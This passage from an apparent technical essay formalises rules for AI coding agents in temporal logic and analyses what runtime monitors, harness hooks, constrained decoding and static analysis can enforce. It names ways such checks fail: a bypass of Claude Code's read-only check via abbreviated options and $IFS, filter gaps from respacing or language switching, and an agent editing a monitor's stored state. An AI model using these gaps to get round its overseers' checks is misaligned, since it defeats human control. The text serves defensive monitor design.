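G(test → ((¬edit S build_ok) ∨ ¬O edit)).

The labels must be defined as carefully as the operators. The labelling function has to detect builds from the output of VS Code's background compiler. If it recognised only `npm run compile` as a build, the agent could never run a test without breaking Rule 1 or Rule 2.

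The size of a step also affects which violations the formula catches. A single `bash` call can build the code, edit it and then test it. If the trace records the call as one step, it loses the order of these events. Then `build_ok`, `edit` and `test` all hold at that step, and the formula accepts it because a successful build at the current step is enough. A more detailed trace from the operating system could separate the three events, and the same formula would then catch the violation.

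### Absence and precedence

Few developers want to write formulas from scratch. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett proposed a small catalogue of templates to fill in. To test it against real requirements, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering areas such as communication protocols, avionics and databases. Of these, 511 (92%) matched a template. That rate may be somewhat inflated, because the three researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications.

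Two of the templates cover most prohibitions. In the absence pattern, an event does not occur; Rule 1 is the plainest case. In the precedence pattern, one event may occur only if another has come first. "Do not update dependencies without approval", which Zheng and colleagues found in an instruction file, is an example:

G(update → O approved), or equivalently ¬update W approved.

The version with W is the form given in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a web page of ready-made formulas for the patterns. It allows the approval to occur at the same step as the update, whereas the formulas in the 1999 paper require the approval to occur at an earlier step. If each step in a trace is a whole shell call, `build && test` is a single step, so whether it can pass depends on which formula is used.

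The precedence formula G(test → O build_ok) is too weak for Rule 2. It reads naturally as "build before testing", but one successful build would permit every later test run, so the five-step run above would pass. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for agents, contains a formula with the same weakness. One of its requirements, for a system that processes video from a car, is that files pass validation before the agent hands them off. *VIGIL* formalises this as "always, if there is a handoff, validation happened at some earlier point". As written, this would accept a run that validates a file, changes it and hands over the changed version, unless the monitor treats the changed file as a new one. *VIGIL* formalises another requirement more carefully, by naming the artifact x and requiring validation of that same x, but plain LTL has no such variables.

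Each pattern also comes with a scope, the stretch of the run over which it applies. Dwyer and colleagues distinguish five: the whole run, before some event, after it, between two events, and after one event until another, where the closing event may never come. Rule 2 with the weak since is an absence pattern with the last of these scopes, since it forbids tests after an edit until a successful build. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' traces, has only future operators, and there one could write it as

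G((edit ∧ ¬build_ok) → (¬test W build_ok)).

### Never where, and never when

About 80% of the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected applied to the whole run, but 44 of the 85 absence specifications applied to only part of it. People who write "never" with some care often don't mean the whole run.

Schneider gives the example of a security rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. As a formula, the rule is G(read → G ¬send), so the ban lasts for the rest of the run. G ¬send alone would block too much, because it would also forbid sending before the read, which is harmless.

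A prohibition also needs a scope in space, so to speak. Suppose an agent pastes an access token into a scratch file to try out a web request, deletes the file, and then commits its other changes. Two readings of "no credentials" give opposite verdicts on this run:

G ¬cred_in_tree (no credential is ever in the working tree, the project's files on disk)

G(commit → ¬cred_in_commit) (no commit contains a credential)

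The run breaks the working-tree rule when the agent saves the scratch file. Deleting the file later doesn't undo the violation, because the run already contains the bad prefix. The run does obey the commit rule (Rule 3). A developer who thinks deleting the file fixes the problem probably has the commit rule in mind. The working-tree rule makes more sense if something such as a backup service copies files as soon as they appear.

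Checking only the finished files would be too weak for Rule 3. The formula G(finish → ¬cred_in_tree), where `finish` marks the end of the run, accepts a run that commits a password and removes it in the next commit, even though the password is still in the commit history.

### Prohibitions that hide an obligation

"Never leave code untested" means that each edit must be followed by a test run:

G(edit → F test).

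Dwyer and colleagues call this the response pattern, the most common in their survey, with 245 of the 555 specifications. It is a liveness property because the agent can still run the tests however long ago it made an edit, so there is no bad prefix for a monitor to find.

The usual remedy is to attach the obligation to an event by which the agent must have met it. A coding run has a natural candidate, the final message that ends the loop. The rule becomes

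G(finish → O tests)

where `tests` means that a step runs the required tests. This is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes end with the agent finishing before it has run them. Li and colleagues use the end of the run in the same way. They class response among their "safety patterns", which is right only because their monitor judges outstanding obligations when the run is over.

As with precedence, O is too permissive here, because an agent could run the tests, then edit the code and finish. The formula G(finish → (¬edit S tests)) prevents this by requiring tests after the last edit. It also requires tests when an agent has only answered a question and edited nothing, but the weak version of "since" again avoids that requirement.

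If the rule applies only at the end of a run, an agent can leave code untested for hours without breaking it, and a run that crashes never reaches `finish`. The alternative is a deadline. Schneider notes that "no user waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is, because a wait that exceeds the maximum is a bad prefix. For a coding agent, the deadline might be 20 tool calls between an edit and the next test run. The number is arbitrary, and an agent in the middle of a large refactoring would have reason to exceed it.

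The remedy works well for tests because the agent can still run them when it tries to finish. It works less well for Ray's example, "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the confirmation never comes, a check at the end detects the problem only after the payment has been made.

### Limits on averages

Some limits apply to a set of traces rather than to each trace separately. Suppose a company requires that its agent average no more than two failed builds per run. A run with five failed builds doesn't by itself break or satisfy this limit, because the average depends on the other runs. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the limit isn't a property, because one can decide whether a trace belongs to a property by looking at that trace alone. Requirements on whole sets of traces are called hyperproperties.

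"No more than five failed builds in a run" is a safety property because the sixth failure completes a bad prefix. A cap on a day's total is also a safety property if the company joins that day's runs into one long trace.

An average within one run is a property of that trace, but it may not be a safety property. One example is the rule "no more than 10% of the tool calls in a run may fail". If the first call fails, the rate is 100%, and nine successful calls bring it down to 10%. As long as the run can go on, the agent can offset any number of failures with enough successful calls, so no prefix is bad. If the harness limits runs to 200 calls, the rule becomes a safety property, because after the 21st failure the remaining calls can't bring the rate back down to 10%.

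### The six rules classified

| Rule | Formula | Kind | What the labels depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never use `npm run compile` | G ¬compile | Invariant | The command in one step |
| 2. Never run tests if there are compilation errors | G(test → (¬edit S build_ok)) | Safety property that needs history | Edits, builds and test runs, in order |
| 3. No credential may appear in a commit | G(commit → ¬cred_in_commit) | Invariant | The contents of each commit |
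| 4. Do not use another component's storage keys to change that component | G ¬foreign_key_use | Invariant in form | Whose key it is, and the purpose of using it |
| 5. The contents of data/servers.csv must never reach an outside host | None yet | Open: a claim about information | What an outsider could learn |
| 6. No code that can delete user data without confirmation may appear | G ¬unsafe_delete | Open: a claim about what code would do | Every way the code could run |

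Rules 3 and 4 are invariants only if the state includes the contents of commits and files, so a trace that records only command names is not enough. Rule 4's formula is as short as Rule 1's because all the difficulty is in deciding whether the proposition `foreign_key_use` is true. Ray makes the same distinction for a rule against emailing personal data. The logic around "contains personal data" is simple, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a given email contains any.

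One could model Rule 5 on Schneider's rule about reading and sending, as G(read_inventory → G ¬send). This formula is a safety property, but it would also forbid the harmless status reports that Rule 5 allows. Schneider argues that information flow is not a property of single traces, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been had the secret been different. So it is still open whether some safety property comes close enough to Rule 5 to be useful.

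Rule 6 can be written as a safety property, `G ¬unsafe_delete`, because the forbidden code appears in a file at an identifiable step. But to check it, a program would have to decide when the label `unsafe_delete` applies. That depends on what the code would do with inputs nobody has typed yet, and there may be no program that always answers such questions correctly.

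## How a monitor checks a rule, and which rules it can enforce

A monitor has to label each step of a run and then check whether the labels so far break the rule. Labelling can be very hard, as Rules 4 and 6 suggest. But if the labels are right, the check itself is simple, and for Rule 2 it needs only one bit of memory.

### From a formula to a few bits

Rule 2 allows a test run only at a step where ¬edit S build_ok holds, meaning that nobody has edited the code since the last successful build. A monitor could check this by searching back through the whole trace at every test run. It doesn't need to, because whether "since" holds at step i depends only on the labels of step i and on whether it held at step i−1. Let s(i) be 1 if it holds at step i and 0 if not. Then

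s(i) = build_ok(i) or (not edit(i) and s(i−1)), with s(0) = 0.

A successful build sets the bit to 1, an edit sets it to 0, and any other step leaves it alone. The rule is broken at any step that runs the tests while the bit is 0. Here is a run of four steps:

| Step | What the agent asks for | s(i−1) | s(i) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A build, which succeeds | 0 | 1 | Allowed |
| 2 | A test run | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
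| 3 | An edit | 1 | 0 | Allowed |
| 4 | A test run | 0 | 0 | Blocked |

If the monitor is a gate, the tests at step 4 never run, so the bit stays at 0 and the agent can build again and retry. A gate also has to allow or block each call before it executes. It can usually recognise a test run or an edit from the request, but only the result shows whether a build succeeded. This is not a problem when the agent builds and tests in separate calls. If the agent requests `build && test` in one shell call, a cautious gate blocks it, even though the shell would run the tests only after a successful build.

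The weak version of the rule, which also allows tests before any edit, uses the same update but starts at s(0) = 1.

*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) shows how to generate such a monitor from any past-time formula. The monitor evaluates every part of the formula at each step, smallest first, and stores two bits per part, one for its current value and one for its value at the previous step. The condition inside Rule 2 has six parts (`test`, `build_ok`, `edit`, ¬edit, the "since" and the whole implication), so the generated monitor needs 12 bits, however long the run. A hand-written monitor needs to keep only one bit between steps, because "since" is the only part whose previous value matters.

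Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, list the update rules for the other past operators. The rule for "once" is o(i) = φ(i) or o(i−1). This bit becomes 1 the first time φ holds and stays 1 from then on. G(test → O build_ok) was too weak for Rule 2 because an edit can't reset the bit.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Formulas about the future are harder to check because their truth may depend on steps the run hasn't reached yet. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore uses three verdicts. A formula is violated if the run so far is a bad prefix, satisfied if every continuation obeys it, and undecided otherwise.

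The approval requirement from earlier, ¬edit U approved, can receive all three verdicts. It starts out undecided. An edit before approval violates it, and an approval before any edit satisfies it whatever the agent does next. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because it can't distinguish a run that has permanently satisfied the rule from one that may still violate it.

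They also give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into the smallest deterministic machine that reaches each verdict as early as possible. For the LTL formulas that Dwyer and colleagues collected, almost all of these machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

A plain prohibition such as G ¬compile stays undecided for as long as the agent could still type the command. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the example of a system in which no error can follow a certain event, so a monitor with a model of that system can report "satisfied" as soon as the event occurs. In a coding run, the end of the loop is such an event, because the harness will execute no more tool calls and every prohibition on the agent's actions that is still unbroken is therefore satisfied.

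A monitor can never reach a verdict on some formulas, whatever the agent does. For example, G(edit → F test), "every edit is eventually followed by a test run", has no bad prefix, because a test could still follow. No prefix guarantees success either, because the agent can always make another edit and never test it. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and co-workers in which 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of specification patterns behaved this way.

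A user who sees "undecided" can't tell whether a verdict may still come, as *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) points out. For example, an agent violates the rule "read the instruction file first, and test every edit eventually" as soon as it starts with anything else, but if it reads the file first, no verdict can follow. This rule is weakly monitorable because some prefix of a run settles it. It is not strongly monitorable, because that requires every prefix to have a continuation that settles the rule.

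A monitor can miss violations even when a rule is strongly monitorable. "Never run `npm run compile`, and test every edit eventually" is strongly monitorable because the agent could run the forbidden command at any time, and the monitor would then report a violation. But an endless run that avoids the command and leaves all its edits untested breaks the rule without the monitor ever reaching a verdict.

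Fischer proposes replacing the verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. This method assumes that the system has finitely many states and a known lower limit on the probability of each transition, which would be hard to establish for a coding agent.

### Testing an invariant or proving it

A monitor can check an invariant by testing the condition after every step. Alternatively, someone can prove once that the condition holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. By induction, the condition then holds after any number of steps.

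A proof about all runs needs a description of the system, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model. But a harness is ordinary software, so one can describe the steps it permits, and a proof based on that description holds whatever the model outputs.

Here is a small example for Rule 3. Git, the program that manages most repositories, has a staging area that holds the changes for the next commit. Suppose the harness can scan text for credentials, and that it permits only these four steps:

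- Edit a file in the project folder.
- Stage a file, if its current contents pass the scan. Git copies the contents into the staging area.
- Remove a file from the staging area.
- Commit what is staged, if the commit message passes the scan.

The goal is to prove that everything the agent commits has passed the scan. A direct proof fails at the last step because the condition doesn't rule out an unscanned file in the staging area, and committing that file would break the condition. The usual remedy is to prove the stronger condition that everything in both the staging area and the agent's commits has passed the scan.

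At the start, the agent has made no commits and the staging area is empty (the harness has to check this), so the stronger condition holds. Editing changes neither the staging area nor the commits. Staging adds only contents that have just passed the scan, and removing a file adds nothing. Committing copies scanned changes and a scanned message into the history. Each step preserves the condition, so it always holds, and the original goal follows from it.

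The proof shows only that the commits passed the scan, so a credential that the scanner doesn't recognise still gets through. It also covers only the four listed steps. The command `git commit -a` stages and commits without a scan in between, so the harness has to refuse it or treat it as two steps. An agent with unrestricted `bash` can run many such commands.

Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone has proved that it can't violate the policy. In proof-carrying code, the program comes with a proof, which the receiving computer checks before running the program.

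### Why a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties

Schneider's 2000 paper shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it reads the steps of a single run and halts the run when the next step would break the policy. The argument is that such a monitor has no information about other runs or about what the current run would do later.

A monitor has no access to other possible runs, so it must judge each run separately. The policy therefore has to be a property P. This requirement excludes limits on averages across several runs.

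The monitor also has no information about future steps. Suppose a run breaks the policy but a later step could repair it, as when an agent has edited code but not yet tested it. The run might end there, so the monitor has to halt it before it gets that far. Halting it also rules out every continuation. A monitor can therefore enforce P only if, whenever a finite run α is outside P, ατ is also outside P for every continuation τ.

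Finally, the monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so if a run σ is outside P, some prefix σ[..i] must already be outside P.

Any run σ that the policy forbids has a forbidden prefix σ[..i], because the monitor must act at a finite point. Every continuation of that prefix is also forbidden, because the monitor can't wait to see whether later steps repair the violation. So σ[..i] is a bad prefix, and since every forbidden run has one, P is a safety property.

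Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor. Schneider gives the example "No user waits longer than a fixed number of seconds", which a monitor can't enforce by halting the program because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps, a monitor can enforce it by halting. The same distinction applies to the deadline between an edit and the next test run. A harness can enforce a limit of 20 tool calls by refusing every further call except the tests, but it can't enforce a limit of 20 minutes.

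The monitor's state also needs protection. If a hook stores Rule 2's bit in a file inside the project folder, the agent can set it to 1 with an ordinary edit. The labels must also be complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule against sending works only if the label covers all of them.

Most harnesses refuse a forbidden call and let the agent try something else, which is less harsh than halting it. Schneider also considered this variant and found that letting monitors refuse calls as well as halt the agent doesn't increase the set of policies they can enforce. Monitors that could refuse but not halt would enforce fewer policies, because under some policies an agent can reach a point where no further step is acceptable.

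### Monitors that hold actions back or add their own

With either refusal or halting, a monitor can only allow an action or block it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action and perform it later, or insert actions that the program never attempted. They require any monitor to ensure that the actions reaching the outside world always obey the rule, and to leave a run unchanged if it already obeys the rule.

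A monitor that can only halt a run meets both requirements for exactly the safety properties that a program can decide on finite runs and that the empty run satisfies. Edit automata can enforce all of these properties and others. They hold back a sequence of actions until it is complete and acceptable, then release all of it, much as a database does with a transaction.

No halting monitor can enforce "every edit is eventually tested", but a harness could enforce it for the real project by having the agent work in a scratch copy. The agent would edit and test there, and the harness would copy the edits to the real project only after a test run. The rule would then hold for the real project at every moment, even if the agent never tested its scratch copy.

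This works because one test run covers every edit before it, so any run that obeys the rule keeps returning to a point where no edits are untested. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules renewal properties: an endless run obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. If each file needed its own test instead, an agent could edit file A, edit B, test A, edit C, test B, and so on forever. Every edit would eventually be tested, but some file would always be untested, so the harness would never reach a point where it could release everything so far. It could release each file separately, but that would change the order of events, which may matter if the files depend on each other.

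Insertion is useful for Rule 2. When the agent asks for tests while the bit is 0, the harness could start a build itself and run the tests only if it succeeds. The agent gets what it wanted without a refusal. (In VS Code's case, the harness would have to wait for the background compiler rather than call `npm run compile`.)

Holding back an action works only if the harness can imitate the action's effects in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor can't hold back an email until it sees how the program handles the reply, because there is no reply unless the email is really sent. A harness can keep an outgoing announcement in a queue until the tests pass, but only if the agent doesn't need an answer before then.

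### Actions a monitor can observe but not stop

Schneider's clock is one of many events that a monitor can observe but not prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable ones, which it can't. In the paper's examples, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop time. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the passing of time completes the violation.

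Their definition of safety is therefore stricter. Every run that breaks the rule, finished or not, must have a bad prefix whose last action the monitor could have prevented. They also describe a system that requests permission from the monitor before each controllable action and tries an alternative if permission is denied. A hook that runs before a tool call works in essentially the same way.

For a coding agent, what the harness can do depends on the action and on when the harness learns of it:

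| Event | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a file | The harness can refuse | The harness can restore the old version |
| The agent sends a message | The harness can refuse | The harness can only report it |
| The user edits a file during the run | The harness can only observe | The harness can update its records |
| Time passes | Nothing can prevent it | The harness can update its records |

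The harness can check a file edit after it happens by running a slow scan and undoing the edit if the scan finds something, provided nothing has read the file in the meantime. A sent message can't be undone, so any check on it has to finish before the message goes out. A monitor that reads network logs a second after messages are sent may detect every violation without preventing any.

Rule 2 is enforceable even though the harness can't prevent the user's edits from setting the bit to 0. The violation occurs only when the agent runs the tests, and the harness can block that. Rule 3 is enforceable in the same way as long as commits go through the harness. The stricter rule that no credential may ever be in the working tree is unenforceable, because the user might paste one into a file.

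### Forbidden text

The simplest case is a string that must never appear in a model's output. A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software that picks them can rule out any token by setting its probability to zero. This technique, called constrained decoding, makes every token a controllable action.

Suppose the banned string is `npm run compile`. A small automaton can enforce the ban by counting how many characters at the end of the output match the beginning of that string. After `npm run comp`, the count is 12 out of 15. Before the model picks each token, the software runs the characters of every candidate through the automaton and masks any token that would bring the count to 15. Here it masks "ile" but allows "are". It also masks "iler", since `npm run compiler` contains the banned string, so a harmless script with that name becomes unavailable.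 Because the automaton matches characters, it works wherever the token boundaries fall. Banning the token "compile" instead would block harmless sentences and miss the word when the model writes it as "comp" followed by "ile".

The software needs access to the model's probabilities to do this. A harness that calls a model over the internet usually lacks that access, but it can run the same automaton over a finished tool call before executing it.

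In July 2026, *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues) compared masking with simply telling the model which words to avoid. It used the game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words. The test covered 194 Italian cards and two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-20b ran both with and without written reasoning before its answer. When the models were not told about the forbidden words, between 46% and 55% of their descriptions contained one.

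In the prompting condition, the instructions listed the forbidden words and banned words with the same root. The researchers also tried two kinds of constrained decoding. One masked, in advance, every token that might begin or continue a forbidden word or a word with the same root. The other let the model finish each word, then compared the word's stem with the list. If the stem matched, the decoder went back to the word's first token, blocked that token at that position, and continued. The table gives the share of descriptions with each kind of slip.

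| Model | Method | Forbidden word itself | Only a related form | Target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompting | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| | Masking in advance | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| | Backtracking | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | Prompting | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| | Masking in advance | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| | Backtracking | 0% | 0.5% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | Prompting | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
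| | Masking in advance | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| | Backtracking | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.4% |

Masking in advance eliminated the forbidden words and their related forms in all three setups. Prompting left some in, though the reasoning model came close to eliminating them. According to the paper's text, this model's only violations were related forms, but the paper's results list a rate of 1.0% for the forbidden words themselves, or about two descriptions. Backtracking let a few violations through on gpt-oss-20b, which should be impossible if the filter works as described.

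On the study's overall accuracy score, however, prompting beats masking for the reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, by 97.4% to 92.3%. The difference comes from the target word, since using it loses the game. The mask didn't cover that word because it was not on the list of forbidden words, and the model used it more often when the masks blocked other words.

Masking in advance also blocked far too much. One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*. The method treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including many unrelated words that start with the same letters. Even so, people guessed the target from 38% of the constrained descriptions, compared with 23% of the prompted ones, though only eight people took part.

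About 6% of the constrained descriptions that people read switched from Italian to another language, and none of the prompted ones did. An English synonym for a forbidden Italian word passes a filter that contains only Italian stems. A string filter for Rule 1 has the same gap. `npm run-script compile` and the original command with an extra space in the middle both do what `npm run compile` does, but neither contains the banned string.

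## Which forbidden things a program can recognise

A monitor for Rule 1 works only as well as its label `compile`. A labelling function that only searches for the command's text misses other spellings of it, even though the formula G ¬compile is correct. How hard a label is to compute depends on what one has to know to decide it. Five levels cover the six rules, from easiest to hardest:

| What decides the label | Example | Rules |
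|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | The command contains `npm run compile` | 1, roughly |
| A pattern in parsed code | The command runs npm's `compile` script, however the agent spells it | 1, and 3 for keys in a known format |
| A recorded event | A build succeeded after the last edit | 2, and part of 5 |
| The behaviour of code that has not run yet | Some input makes the code delete user data unasked | 6 |
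| Somebody's intent | The code uses the key only to change the other component | 4 |

Parsing turns a command into a tree that shows which word is the program and which are its arguments, so an extra space no longer matters. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability that shows why parsing helps. Attackers could bypass Claude Code's check for read-only commands by abbreviating options and by writing `$IFS`, a shell variable that normally stands for a space.

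CARE is a checker for shell commands. It strips simple disguises from a command, parses it, and scores it by what it does, which paths it touches and which known dangerous patterns it matches. It can therefore allow a command that reads a system file and block one that writes to it. On a test set balanced between harmful and harmless commands, CARE wrongly flagged 0.91% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 85.64%, against 72.62% for the best baseline with fixed rules. CARE's F1 score and false alarm rate together imply that it caught about 76% of the harmful commands. It sends borderline cases to a language model, but its F1 score was still 84.99% without the model.

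Parsing a command doesn't reveal what happens inside a script that the command starts. A record of every process that starts would fill this gap for Rule 1, because npm appears in the record no matter what calls it. Such records are also enough to check Rule 2. They aren't enough for Rule 5, because they can show that data was sent to an outside host, but not always whether the data reveals what was in the inventory.

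A program can easily check Rule 3 for keys in a known format. But a password such as "sunshine42" is a credential only because some system accepts it, and a program can't tell that from the text alone.

Rule 4 mixes several levels. A program can find a write to `terminal.integrated.fontSize` by matching a pattern, and it can look up the key's owner. Whether the agent used the key *only* to change the terminal depends on the agent's purpose. Because one rule can mix levels, *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) sorts the conditions within a rule rather than whole rules. For example, if a firm must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three days, a program can check the deadline, but somebody has to judge what is material.

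Rhodes asked four language models to do this sorting. Of 24 conditions in an AI agent's rules that required judgement, the models wrongly assigned between 29% and 71% to a fixed check. The sample is small, and another language model supplied the reference answers, but the error is dangerous because when a system relies on a fixed check, nothing prompts a further review. *TellOnce* (2026), which learns rules from users' corrections, is more cautious. If it can't validate an automated check for a clear rule, it keeps the rule as guidance for the agent.

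### False alarms when violations are rare

A label that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers for Rule 3, that agents make 10,000 commits and ten of them contain a credential. A scanner that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the clean commits would flag nine commits that contain a credential and about 100 that don't.

| | Credential | No credential | Total |
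|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. In general, if b is the share of commits with a credential, r the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of clean commits that it flags, then

P(credential | alarm) = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Cutting the false-alarm rate f to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms, and 47% of alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to CARE, whose alarms were right about 99% of the time on the balanced test set. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful and CARE's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its alarms would be right.

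Eleven false alarms for each real one may be acceptable for Rule 3, since a leaked credential can do far more harm than losing a few minutes to checking, but would be too many for Rule 1. False alarms also do more harm if people stop reading the alarms. Letting the agent dismiss false alarms would save people's time, but then it could dismiss real ones too.

Making the scanner stricter usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Ray shows that any given information allows a best possible trade-off between the two, which no combination of checks using the same information can beat. For example, a made-up key in a test file can look exactly like a real one, so a scanner that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Testing whether the service accepts the key would provide new information and could reduce both kinds of error.

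### Why no program can check Rule 6 perfectly

A property of a program is syntactic if it depends on how the code is written, such as containing the word DELETE. It is semantic if it depends only on what the code does, such as being able to delete user data without confirmation. To decide a property is to determine correctly, in finite time, whether any given program has it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can decide a semantic property of programs in a general-purpose language unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

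Rice's theorem is about the results that programs compute, so it does not directly cover actions they take along the way, such as deleting data. But Rule 6 can be proved undecidable with a short argument from the halting problem, which no program can solve: deciding, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

Suppose a program D could determine whether any program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and runs D to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If D outputs yes, G loops forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own text, it stops exactly when D outputs that it doesn't, so D is wrong about G.

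Next, suppose a perfect checker K for Rule 6 existed. Take any program M, with its input built in, and write this code:

1. Simulate M, so that nothing M does affects real data.
2. Delete all user data without asking.

If M stops, the code reaches line 2 and deletes the data. If M never stops, the code stays on line 1 forever and deletes nothing. K would therefore forbid the code exactly when M stops, which would solve the halting problem. So K can't exist. (The simulation matters because M might otherwise delete data itself.)

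*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a concrete case of the same construction, which comes from earlier work. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program did nothing forbidden in a test run of a million steps.

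Real computers have finite memory, so their programs must eventually stop or repeat a state, which makes the question decidable in principle. But a program with m bits of memory can have 2^m states, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs. For 300 bits, that is about 10^90 steps.

The limit is also one-sided. A program that tries more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually find one that makes the code delete data unasked, if such an input exists, but otherwise the search never ends. But for a simple version of Rule 5, which requires a program's output to be the same for either of two secrets, Pérez-Acle proves that no general procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

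Useful checks are still possible. The proof rules out only a checker that always answers and is right about every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a verdict, and much ordinary code is easy to show to be safe. For example, a checker can establish that a function that adds two numbers and calls nothing else deletes no data.

To measure how often hard cases arise, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of eight steps missed 30.2%, and one of 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That may be too optimistic for Rule 6, because random programs are not much like the code that agents write. For example, a short test would miss the deletion in a routine job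 that removes accounts after 30 days without a login.

### What static analysis, monitors and rewriting can enforce

The proof concerns checking code before it runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares this with watching the program as it runs and with changing it beforehand. In the paper, a policy divides programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For a prohibition, a program is acceptable if none of its possible runs breaks the rule.

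| Mechanism | What it does | Policies it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Accepts or rejects a program before it runs | Exactly the decidable ones |
| Monitor | Intervenes while the program runs | Only co-recursively enumerable ones, and not all of those |
| Rewriting | Changes the program before it runs | A class that matches no level of the standard hierarchy, for some definitions of "same behaviour" |

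By definition, static analysis must give a correct answer in finite time, so it can enforce "the program stops within 100 steps" but not "the program never stops". One advantage is that it finds violations before anything has happened. *CaMeLoT* (2026) applies it to an agent's plan. If the plan would cut a computer off from the network without the required approval, the check can find this before the agent spends time and model calls on the earlier steps.

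A policy is co-recursively enumerable if some procedure rejects every unacceptable program in finite time and runs forever on every acceptable one. Monitors can enforce only such policies because a monitor must be able to judge any finite prefix of a run. A procedure can therefore apply the monitor's test to every finite prefix of a program's possible runs, one at a time. If the program can break the rule, the procedure eventually finds a bad prefix and rejects the program.

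Schneider's earlier argument limited monitors to safety properties, and this result adds that the test must be computable. Later work had treated the co-recursively enumerable policies as exactly the ones that monitors can enforce, but Hamlen and colleagues show that monitors can't enforce some of them. For example, a monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce "the program must never halt", because halting the program would break the policy. They argue that the policies monitors can enforce are those that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting.

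A rewritten program must always obey the policy, and if the original already obeyed it, the new program must behave the same way. A rewriter can sometimes meet both conditions without finding out whether the original obeyed the policy. Suppose a program must behave as if a secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, but a rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before.

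The standard hierarchy in the table is the arithmetic hierarchy, which classifies questions by how many alternating quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") they need before a decidable test. Hamlen's lecture slides, *Enforceability Theory*, give "the program always halts" as an example with two: for every input, there is a step at which the program halts. The policies that program rewriting can enforce don't correspond to any level of this hierarchy, because they include some high in it but exclude some lower ones. For example, rewriting can enforce "stop on the same inputs as program U" by replacing every program with U, but it can't enforce "stop on at least one input", which is lower in the hierarchy.

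This theorem depends on what counts as the same behaviour. If a program can decide whether two programs behave the same way, static analysis can enforce every prohibition on individual runs that rewriting can.

By these definitions, static analysis cannot enforce "never delete user data without confirmation", but a monitor easily can, by blocking any unconfirmed deletion. The harness is absent when the code in Rule 6 runs, so a developer would have to build the monitor into the product, for example by routing every deletion through a function that first checks for the user's confirmation. Rewriting the product this way makes it safe, but it replaces a rule about what code may appear with one about what the code may do.

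### Checking Rule 6 anyway

A developer who still wants to check the code before it ships has to accept a different question or an incomplete answer.

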